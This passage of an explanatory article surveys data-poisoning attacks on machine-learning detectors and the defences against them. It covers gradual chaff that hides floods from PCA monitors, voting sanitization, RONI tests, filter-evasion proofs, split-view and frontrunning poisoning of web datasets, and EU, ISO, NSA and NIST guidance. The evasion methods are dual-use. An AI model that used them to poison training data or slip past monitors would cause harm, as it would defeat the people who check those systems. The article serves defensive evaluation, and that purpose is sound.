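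Rubinstein and colleagues tested the poisoning attack on traffic from Abilene, a network with 12 access points, using 2,016 five-minute measurements per week. The monitor missed 4% of attacks when it was trained on clean data. Adding chaff that increased traffic on the affected links by an average of 4% doubled the miss rate, and a 10% increase raised it to 24%. The more effective of the two methods added extra chaff when the access point was already busy. Using more principal components did not help the defender.

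A gradual attack worked even better. When the attacker increased the volume by 5% a week for three weeks, the flood had a 50% chance of escaping detection. The total increase was about 16%, but an operator who compared each week only with the last would see a 5% rise, which could pass for ordinary growth.

A comparison with an older baseline would reveal the full change. The detectors in *The Boiling Frog Threshold* (2026), for example, compare a model's recent prediction errors with those from before any drift began. An attacker can't move a frozen baseline. But genuine growth will eventually set off the same alarm, and the operator then has to decide whether the new data are safe to learn from.

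In *Antidote*, Rubinstein, Nelson and colleagues (2009) developed ANTIDOTE, a defence for the PCA monitor. It finds the main directions of variation with a robust method, which gives extreme measurements less influence. If traffic on a route has a standard deviation of 1 and chaff adds 10 units to a tenth of the measurements, the variance rises from 1 to 10. The median distance from the median, a robust measure of spread, rises only from 0.67 to 0.77.

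The robust detector resisted poisoning much better than ordinary PCA and produced fewer false alarms when poisoned. Such robust measures work because extreme values are a minority. An attacker who could send chaff most of the time would make it part of the typical pattern.

### Voting across time slices

*Casting out Demons* (Cretu, Stavrou and colleagues, 2008), the paper that gave data sanitization its name, addresses the same weakness by dividing the data by time. The method relies on the assumption that any one attack appears in only a few short periods. It splits the recorded traffic into time slices and trains a separate small model on each. Every model then checks every packet in a second set of traffic, and the system discards packets that more than a share V of the models classify as abnormal. A final detector learns from the rest.

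If an attack appears in a share p of the slices, the models trained on those slices may accept it, but the others should flag it. The system therefore removes the attack if 1 − p is greater than V. With V = 0.35, an attacker would have to contaminate at least 65 of 100 slices.

Cretu and colleagues used 500 hours of traffic from three servers. They trained 100 models on three-hour slices, used the next 100 hours to train the final detector, and tested it on the remaining 100. The table gives the percentage of attack packets that Anagram, a detector based on short byte sequences, caught on each server.

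| Server | No cleaning | Voting | Voting, with an attack packet in every slice |
|---|---|---|---|
| www1 | 0 | 100 | 29 |
| www | 0 | 100 | 38 |
| lists | 0 | 100 | 36 |

Voting raised the false-alarm rate to at most 0.34%. The perfect detection rates are somewhat optimistic, because the researchers chose the value of V that gave the best results. They also cover only the attacks the researchers could identify in the traffic, all against the web forum software phpBB. A second detector, Payl, improved less, reaching detection rates between 61% and 87%.

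The last column shows the result when the attacker expects the vote. Cretu and colleagues added one particular attack packet to every slice and to the data for the final detector, and most of the models then accepted it. The attacker has to be present in enough different periods but doesn't need to send a large volume of traffic.

This attack depended on repeating the same packet. In another test, the researchers put 20 samples of disguised attack code in every slice, each generated separately so that it looked different. The models still flagged all 100 samples in the second set of traffic.

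To deal with persistent attacks, Cretu and colleagues propose that several sites share models of the traffic they have rejected. When one of three servers was poisoned, sharing raised average detection from about 45–52% to 100%. The more careful version of sharing did this without adding false alarms and took 11 to 33 minutes per server.

An attacker could respond by sending the same packet to every participating site. A malicious participant could also report ordinary traffic as abnormal, so that the others discard good data. Cretu and colleagues leave defences against such participants to future work.

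### Testing each email before learning from it

Spam filters have a related problem, because they learn from mail that spammers send. In *Exploiting Machine Learning to Subvert Your Spam Filter* (2008), Nelson and colleagues showed that an attacker who controls 1% of the training messages can make SpamBayes, an open-source filter, useless. The attacker sends emails packed with ordinary words. When the filter trains on these emails as spam, it associates the words with spam and blocks legitimate mail that contains them.

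One of their defences, the RONI test, checks each message before the filter learns from it. The defender trains the filter with and without the message and compares the accuracy on messages whose labels are already known. If including the message makes accuracy noticeably worse, the defender rejects it. Jagielski and colleagues later tried this test on regression models.

The test is well suited to catching emails stuffed with dictionary words, because each one does a lot of harm. It is less suited to catching poison whose effects build up gradually. With 200 known messages, the smallest measurable fall in accuracy is half a percentage point. If an attacker sends 100 emails that would each lower accuracy by a tenth of a point, most will probably pass, but together they could lower it by 10 points. A targeted attack on one expected email might not change the filter's accuracy on the known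 messages at all. Testing messages in batches would reveal more of the combined damage, but the defender might have to discard good mail along with the bad.

### Filters fitted to a clean starting set

The defender can instead fit a fixed filter to trusted data before the stream begins. Wang, Jha and Chaudhuri (2019), in *An Investigation of Data Poisoning Defenses for Online Learning*, examined this approach for a linear classifier that updates after every accepted example.

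With the logistic loss, each update adds a positive multiple of yx to the model's parameters, where x is the example and y is its label, +1 or −1. Whether the attacker can reach a chosen target model therefore depends on which update directions the permitted examples allow.

Suppose a model has one feature x, the class centroids are at +2 and −2, and the model predicts +1 when θx is positive. If the filter accepts only points within 1.5 of their class centroid, accepted examples labelled +1 lie between 0.5 and 3.5, and those labelled −1 lie between −3.5 and −0.5. The product of the label y and x is positive in both classes, so every update raises θ, and no amount of poison can make θ negative and reverse the classifier.

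If the filter accepts points within 2.5 of the centroid, the attacker can submit the point −0.5 with the label +1, which lowers θ. If θ starts at 2 and the learning rate is 1, seven such points in a row are enough to reverse the classifier.

Wang and colleagues prove similar conditions for data with many features:

- **A filter that limits only the size of x** always lets the attacker approach the target quickly. The number of poisoned points grows only with the logarithm of the precision required.
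- **The centroid-distance filter** allows a fast attack if its radius around either class includes the origin, the point where every feature is zero. The target is out of reach if the clean centroids both push the model away from it and the radius is too small for any permitted example to push the other way.
- **The slab filter** also allows a fast attack if either slab includes the origin. If neither does, and reaching the target would mean moving against the direction that separates the centroids, no attack can reach it.

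These results concern one target at a time. An attacker who can't reverse the classifier may still be able to push it in directions that the slab doesn't restrict.

Tests on four datasets broadly agreed with the theory, although the boundaries between success and failure were not exactly where it predicted. The slab was potentially the strongest filter, able to keep 70–80% of the clean examples and still prevent attackers from reaching the reversed model. It appeared weaker in the work of Koh and colleagues, whose attacks passed the slab and other filters on the IMDB film reviews. But Wang and colleagues reduced each review to 100 features, far fewer than in the earlier work, and their filter had clean centroids.

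An attacker who reaches a target at the end of training also doesn't necessarily do harm throughout the stream. In the one-feature example, after the seven poisoned points have reversed θ, a single clean point at +2 restores it to about 1.0. Wang and colleagues prove that on a similarly simple task, an attacker who adds one poisoned point for every ten clean ones can cause errors on at most 10% of the clean points.

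Another task has 10,000 features, and each clean example carries information about only one of them. The same amount of poison almost certainly causes errors on at least half of the first million clean examples in this task. Poisoning succeeds when the attacker can mislead the model faster than clean data can correct it.

The real datasets showed the same pattern when 10% of the stream was poisoned. Errors were lowest on a breast-cancer dataset with nine features and highest on the film reviews, where weak filters allowed more mistakes than there were poisoned points. The best thresholds usually kept 70% or 90% of the clean examples. Stricter filters slowed the attack but left the model with too little clean data.

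The clean starting set eventually becomes outdated, so a filter that never changes will reject new kinds of legitimate data. Updating the filter with incoming data exposes it to gradual poisoning again.

### Certificates for a continuing stream

Kloft and Laskov's limit doesn't grow with the length of the attack, so it is a simple guarantee for a continuing stream. It applies to the average position of the centre, though random variation around that average shrinks as the detector's memory grows. It also requires a cap on the attacker's share of the traffic, but an operator may not know that share, and an attacker with many hijacked computers could raise it.

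The certificates for neural networks by Sosnin and colleagues are harder to use here. On an endless stream, the certificates' limits on the parameters would probably become too wide to be useful unless the operator periodically restarted from a trusted model.

The certificates in *Keeping up with dynamic attackers* suit this setting better than many earlier ones because they don't assume that the attacker chooses all the poisoned data in advance.

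### Recorded traffic and working systems

Researchers using recorded data can run the same week of traffic with and without poison and attribute the difference to the attack, which would be almost impossible on a live network. They can also use real attacks and real variation in traffic, so the experiments by Kloft and Laskov are better evidence about web servers than a simulation with bell-shaped data.

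On a live network, unlike in a recording, an operator might notice the extra traffic, block its source or retrain the detector early. Physical systems react too. Kravchik and Shabtai (2020), in *Can't Boil This Frog*, study detectors for industrial control systems, where false readings may cause the controller to change what the plant does next. *Poisoning Cyber Physical Attack Detectors Extended* therefore examines how well poisoning works against a control system that counters it.

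None of these studies documents an attacker who deliberately poisoned a working system and got past its data filter. The closest case is the traffic that Cretu and colleagues recorded, which already contained real attacks on the web forums. When Anagram was trained on this traffic without cleaning, it learned to treat the attacks as normal and missed every later one. The attackers were presumably targeting the forums, not the detector, and had no filter to get past. But the case shows that harmful data can enter a training set and cause a detector to miss attacks even when nobody planned it.

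The lack of a documented case is weak evidence that such attacks don't happen, because a successful one would raise no alarm. An operator who later discovered an intrusion might not check whether the attacker had first shifted the detector's baseline.

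## What a distribution-based data check can show about a safety-critical system

Developers of safety-critical systems, whose failure could injure people, usually have to convince others that their training data are sound. An outlier filter is convenient evidence because it produces figures, such as the share of known defects it caught. But such a figure may be a good measure of how well the filter catches accidental errors and still be no guide to whether it catches deliberate manipulation. *Robustness and Cybersecurity in the EU Artificial Intelligence Act* (2025) notes that changes to training data can alter a model's outputs whether or not they are adversarial. The main laws and standards largely treat the two kinds of change separately.

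### Requirements on errors and requirements on attacks

The European Commission's *Article 10*, in the amended text of July 2026, sets data-quality requirements for systems that the EU's AI Act classes as high-risk. Training, validation and test data must be relevant, sufficiently representative and, "to the best extent possible, free of errors and complete". Their statistical properties must also suit the people on whom the system will be used. Developers must consider where the data came from, how to clean them and what gaps remain. The article doesn't mention deliberate manipulation.

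The European Commission's *Article 15* covers manipulation. Its fourth paragraph concerns resilience to errors, faults and inconsistencies, and its fifth concerns attacks by "unauthorised third parties". That phrase presumably includes people who are allowed to submit data but not to change how the system behaves. Where appropriate, developers must take measures to prevent, detect, respond to, resolve and control data poisoning. The article does not prescribe a method or a minimum detection rate. According to the Official Journal of the European Union's *Article 15*, the article applies from 2 December 2027 to the high-risk uses in Annex III, such as recruitment, and from 2 August 2028 to products under Annex I, such as medical devices.

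An outlier filter can help a developer meet Article 10 but do little to help meet the fifth paragraph of Article 15, because a few hundred poisoned records that resemble the rest would leave the statistical properties of a large dataset almost unchanged.

The ISO/IEC 5259 series covers data quality for machine learning, and ISO (2024) describes its second part as a set of measurable characteristics for assessing and reporting that quality. The European edition, ISO (2025), lists 23 characteristics, including accuracy, completeness, balance and representativeness. Credibility and traceability are the most relevant to poisoning, but none of the 23 specifically covers resistance to manipulation.

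For road vehicles, ISO/PAS 8800 (2024) covers unsafe behaviour caused by inadequate AI outputs, systematic errors or random hardware faults. Poisoning could lead to inadequate outputs, but carmakers handle deliberate attacks mainly under a cybersecurity standard, ISO/SAE 21434.

Two sets of official guidance deal with poisoning directly. One is *AI Data Security* (2025), which the US National Security Agency (NSA) wrote with other US agencies and partners in Australia, New Zealand and the UK. It recommends anomaly detection to remove suspicious points before training, and sanitization before every training or fine-tuning run. It reasons that detectors can recognise "statistically deviant patterns", and the filters in the earlier experiments rest on the same assumption. The agencies concede that filtering web-scale data is a "best-effort endeavor" and that subtle edits which look valid to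 human reviewers are harder to stop.

Their advice on telling attacks from drift, the ordinary change in data over time, is weaker. They suggest that slow changes are more likely to be drift and abrupt ones more likely to be attacks. That may be true in most cases, but an operator who relied on it would overlook a patient attacker, such as the one who hid a network flood by adding 5% more junk traffic each week.

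NIST is more explicit about the limits of sanitization, which it says works better when the attacker controls a relatively large share of the data and less well against stealthy attacks. It calls targeted poisoning "notoriously challenging" to defend against and cites the proof by Jagielski and colleagues that some attacks on small groups are impossible to prevent. It also reports that two of the feature-space filters, Spectral Signatures and activation clustering, failed against clean-label backdoors in malware classifiers.

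NIST's review also reports that, without assumptions about the attack, a backdoor is indistinguishable from a natural feature of the data. If every photograph of a road sign with a yellow sticker has the label "speed limit", an attacker may have planted the stickers, or one town may mark its speed limits that way.

### A detection rate for the wrong defects

Developers often test a data check by seeding, which means adding known defects and counting how many the check finds. Suppose a dataset has 100,000 records and the filter removes the 5% with the highest outlier scores. If the developer adds 300 random defects, such as swapped digits and wrong units, and the filter removes 285 of them, the detection rate is 95%.

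The developer then reasons that if an attacker poisoned 300 of the 100,000 records, the filter would also remove about 285 and leave 15. This doesn't follow. The detection rate is

Pr[s(x, y) > t]

where s is the outlier score, t is the threshold, and (x, y) is a defect drawn from some source. Changing the source changes the rate, even if the filter stays exactly the same.

If the poisoned records get the same spread of scores as genuine ones, the filter can't distinguish them and removes 5% of each. If the attacker keeps every poisoned record inside the feasible set, the filter removes none of the poisoned records.

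| Source of the 300 bad records | Removed | Left in | Share of the remaining data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random defects, as in the seeding test | 285 | 15 | 0.02% |
| Poison with the same scores as genuine data | about 15 | about 285 | 0.30% |
| Poison kept inside the feasible set | 0 | 300 | 0.32% |

In the second row, the filter discards 5,000 records and leaves the share of poison unchanged. In the third, all 5,000 discarded records are genuine, so the share of poison rises slightly.

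Planting more random defects would reduce only the uncertainty that comes from which ones the developer happened to plant. With 300 defects, that uncertainty in the 95% figure is about two and a half percentage points either way, and with 30,000 it would be about a quarter of a point. Neither margin accounts for the difference between a random defect and a chosen one, which is 95 points in this example.

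The number of poisoned records a filter leaves in is also a poor measure of the harm. In the image experiments by Yang and colleagues, about 40 of 500 poisoned images were enough for an attack to succeed, so a filter that removed most of the poison might still not stop the attack.

### What a dataset that passes can tell the developer

A check that finds nothing suspicious is some evidence that a dataset is clean. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 200 of 2,000 datasets are poisoned, 100 by careless attackers and 100 by careful ones. A check flags 95 of the carelessly poisoned datasets, none of the carefully poisoned ones, and no clean ones.

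Of the 1,905 datasets that pass, 105 are poisoned, so passing the check lowers the chance that a dataset is poisoned from 10% to about 5.5%. But careful attackers, whom the check can't detect, poisoned 100 of those 105. A second check of the same kind would therefore reduce the risk very little.

The developer of a safety-critical system therefore needs to know which attackers are plausible. Passing the check is reassuring if the main worry is vandalism by bored users, but much less so if an attacker has the time and money to study the system. *Data Poisoning Primer* (Hershkovitz, 2026), a study for Israel's Institute for National Security Studies, finds that screening tools have difficulty detecting poisoned samples designed to look valid. It concludes that no single layer of defence can reliably prevent poisoning.

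### The case for keeping the filter

Accidental errors are common, and removing them is worthwhile even if nobody attacks the system. Filters also catch poison from attackers who don't know about them or don't try to evade them. In Paudice and colleagues' experiments on spam data, for example, a filter fitted to trusted data appeared to remove all the poison that an attacker had optimised without accounting for detection.

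A filter also limits how far each poisoned point can shift the model. Suppose a model learns an average from 100,000 sensor readings whose true mean is 0. Without a filter, an attacker can raise the average by about 0.03 with a single false reading of 3,000. If a fixed filter rejects anything more than 10 units from the true mean, the attacker needs 300 false readings of 10 for the same shift, though the filter detects none of them.

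An attacker who has to plant 300 records instead of one may need access to more accounts or sensors, and leaves more evidence for other defences to find. The limit a filter sets is looser for data with many features, as the attacks on text classifiers showed, and poisoned records may shift a filter that is computed from the data. Even a loose limit is better than none, because an attacker who can use arbitrarily extreme values needs neither skill nor patience.

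NIST describes the result as a trade-off between attack success and detectability. A filter that forces attackers to do less damage to avoid detection is useful even if it detects none of their attacks, but a developer has to measure the damage to show this benefit.

### Rare records that the system needs

In the example with 100,000 records, at least 4,700 of the 5,000 that the filter discards are genuine, whatever the attacker does. An outlier filter discards the least typical 5%, which may be the most important records in a safety-critical system, whereas losing a random 5% of a large dataset would hardly matter.

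*Stealthy Poisoning Attacks Bypass Defenses in Regression Settings* lists aircraft-engine monitoring among the uses of regression models. An engine that is about to fail should produce unusual readings, which the monitor is meant to recognise. Suppose 200 of the 100,000 records come from the hours before a failure, and the filter removes 160 of them. The model then has only 40 examples of a failing engine to learn from. If it misses every such case in a test set with the original proportions, its accuracy falls by only 0.2 percentage points, so overall accuracy won't reveal the problem.

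Aggressive filtering can conflict with the AI Act's data requirements, since a dataset without its rare cases may no longer be sufficiently representative or complete. The NSA guidance recommends removing statistical outliers, but it also recommends representative training data and attention to edge cases. A developer who follows this guidance has to decide which outliers to keep.

A project can hold flagged records for review instead of deleting them. At one minute each, reviewing 5,000 records takes about 83 hours, which is feasible for many safety-critical projects. An engineer can probably recognise genuine pre-failure readings, but reviewers are much less reliable at spotting poison with a correct label, as the study of professional annotators found.

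The developer could also exempt known rare categories from the filter. This protects the genuine records but widens the range of data that can pass, and an attacker who knows about the exemption can put poisoned records in those categories. If a category has only 200 genuine records, the attacker can easily outnumber them. Any exempt category therefore needs stricter control over who can add records to it.

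A seeding test can also create false confidence. If managers read "95% of defects detected" as protection against attackers, they may decide that they don't need to secure the data sources, which would leave the system less safe than if nobody had run the test. Some filters also make a poisoned model worse, as several did in the regression experiments.

### An adequate test

NIST argues that researchers who propose a defence should also try to break it, because defences often appear powerful and then quickly fail against attacks their designers didn't foresee. Its clearest examples come from a related field, detecting inputs that an attacker has altered to fool a trained model. Two researchers bypassed ten published detectors, and a later group bypassed 13 defences by designing attacks for each. To support claims about poisoning, a test also needs to include attacks designed to defeat the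 specific defence.

The developer should first set the attacker's budget, based on how the data arrive. If one supplier provides 2% of the records, the test should include an attacker who controls 2%. The developer should also test smaller and larger amounts, because TraceGuard had trouble with small amounts of poison and several regression defences had trouble with large amounts.

The developer should state what the attacker in each test knows, and include at least one attacker who knows the filter, its threshold and the training procedure. Testing against an attacker without this knowledge is useful as a minimum standard. If generic stealthy poison passes the filter, as it did in the regression experiments, the developer doesn't need a more elaborate attack to show that the filter is inadequate.

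The developer must fit the detector in the test exactly as in real use. If the working system will fit it to incoming data, the test must fit it to data that include the poison. The sphere and slab filters that Steinhardt and colleagues tested on handwritten digits worked well with the true centroids but failed badly with centroids computed from heavily poisoned data. Settings must also match real use, so if a defence has a setting for the amount of poison, the developer should use a realistic estimate instead of the true figure.

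The attack used in the test has to target this particular filter, with enough computing time and several starting points, and the test report should state how much effort went into the attack. The attack also has to work when the filter is off, because otherwise its failure against the filter is not evidence that the filter stopped it.

Assessing the harm from poisoning requires measuring at least the average error and the error on critical inputs, such as data from failing engines or images of pedestrians at night. Article 15 of the EU AI Act requires developers to declare accuracy figures in the instructions for use, but average accuracy can stay high even when a targeted attack causes errors on critical inputs.

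Finally, the developer needs to compare results with and without the filter, on both clean and poisoned data. The table illustrates this with invented error rates, in per cent.

| Training data | Filter | Average error | Error on critical inputs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | Off | 2.0 | 4 |
| Clean | On | 2.1 | 9 |
| Poison designed without regard to the filter | Off | 6.0 | 30 |
| Poison designed without regard to the filter | On | 2.2 | 10 |
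| Poison designed to pass the filter | Off | 2.3 | 26 |
| Poison designed to pass the filter | On | 2.4 | 31 |

The fair comparison is between the strongest attack on each system, because an attacker who knows about the filter would switch to the other poison. On critical inputs, the strongest attack causes 30% error without the filter and 31% with it, so the filter offers no protection against a capable attacker. A developer who ran only the first four tests would wrongly conclude that it cuts this error from 30% to 10%. The filter also more than doubles the error on critical inputs when there is no attack. It prevents most of the damage to average error, which could justify it in a film recommender but probably not in an engine monitor.

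NIST recommends evaluating such qualities together instead of one at a time, and admits that this makes defences harder to rank. A filter that improves one of them and worsens another isn't simply better or worse than no filter.

The number of trials also matters. If 20 separate targeted attacks all fail, the true success rate could still be as high as 14% at the usual 95% confidence level. Showing that it is below 1% takes about 300 failures in a row. Even then, the result applies only to the attack method tested, and ruling out a stronger one requires a certificate.

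### Provenance, access control and trusted data

An outlier filter checks a record's values. Other defences use information the values don't provide, such as where the record came from and who could have changed it. An attacker can't evade these defences by making the values look ordinary, but each depends on its own assumption.

Provenance records show where data came from and every later change to it. NSA recommends keeping them in a signed ledger where people can add entries but not delete them. It also recommends cryptographic hashes, which are short codes computed from a file. A file's hash changes if anyone alters the file.

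Hashes are effective against split-view poisoning. Some large image datasets are lists of web links, and an attacker can buy expired domains on the list and replace the images there. NSA puts the cost of effective poisoning at around $1,000 in many cases and as little as $60 in some. If the curators stored a hash of each image when they made the list, anyone who downloads a replacement can detect the change and discard the image.

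The same hashes are useless against frontrunning, in which an attacker edits a site such as Wikipedia shortly before it publishes a scheduled copy of its contents. The official copy then contains the false text, so its hash matches. According to an analysis that NSA cites, attackers could poison as much as 6.5% of Wikipedia this way. Hashes help only if the data were clean when someone computed the hash. Signatures have the same weakness, since a hijacked sensor can sign false readings with a valid key.

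NSA also suggests asking suppliers to certify that their data and models are free from known compromised data. Because this covers only known compromises, a supplier who relied on an outlier filter could honestly sign the statement and still pass on everything the filter missed.

Provenance also helps after an attack. NIST describes poison forensics, a technique for tracing a model's misbehaviour back to the training examples responsible. If the 300 poisoned records all came from a supplier of 2,000, a developer who knows which supplier each record came from can remove those 2,000 and retrain. Without that information, the developer may have to distrust all 100,000. Either way, somebody must first notice the misbehaviour, perhaps after it has caused harm.

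Access control limits who can add or change data. It depends on those people being honest and on nobody having stolen their credentials, and it can't keep attackers out of a system that accepts data from the public. NIST describes an incident in which attackers had no need to break in and used a popular virus-sharing platform to submit many similar samples of one ransomware family to the VirusTotal malware service, so that it would misclassify the family.

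Even an open system can limit how much each contributor supplies. If no account may add more than 10 records, an attacker needs 30 accounts to add 300. The limit only works if accounts are hard to create in bulk, for instance because each requires proof of identity. It also gives the developer a defensible estimate of how many records an attacker could add, and certificates based on voting can't guarantee anything without one.

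For data collected from the web, the NSA suggests a consensus rule, such as accepting an image and its caption only if they appear together on many different sites. This assumes that the attacker can't control that many sites. Like an outlier filter, the rule can also reject accurate information about a rare subject, which may appear on only one or two sites.

A developer can use trusted data as a reference for fitting a filter and testing the finished model. The data have to be clean, up to date and representative of the critical cases. They should also come through a different route from the training data. If the same compromised supplier provides both, the test set may contain the same false labels, and the model will score well for reproducing them.

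Measures such as a contribution limit and a signed ledger reinforce an outlier filter better than a second filter would, because they fail for different reasons than the filter does. Koh and colleagues built single attacks that each got past five different outlier filters, but an attacker who also has to defeat the limit and the ledger must solve a separate problem for each.

Hershkovitz advises operators to assume that some poisoning will occur anyway and to plan for working with a system they can't fully trust. The European Commission's text of Article 15 mentions backup and fail-safe plans as ways to make systems robust. A backup model trained on the same data could share the same fault, so the fallback should depend on something the attacker can't reach. For example, a system that recommends warfarin doses could cap them at a maximum set by doctors, whatever the model predicts. That would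 prevent the extreme overdoses in the experiments by Jagielski and colleagues, though an attacker could still shift doses within the permitted range.
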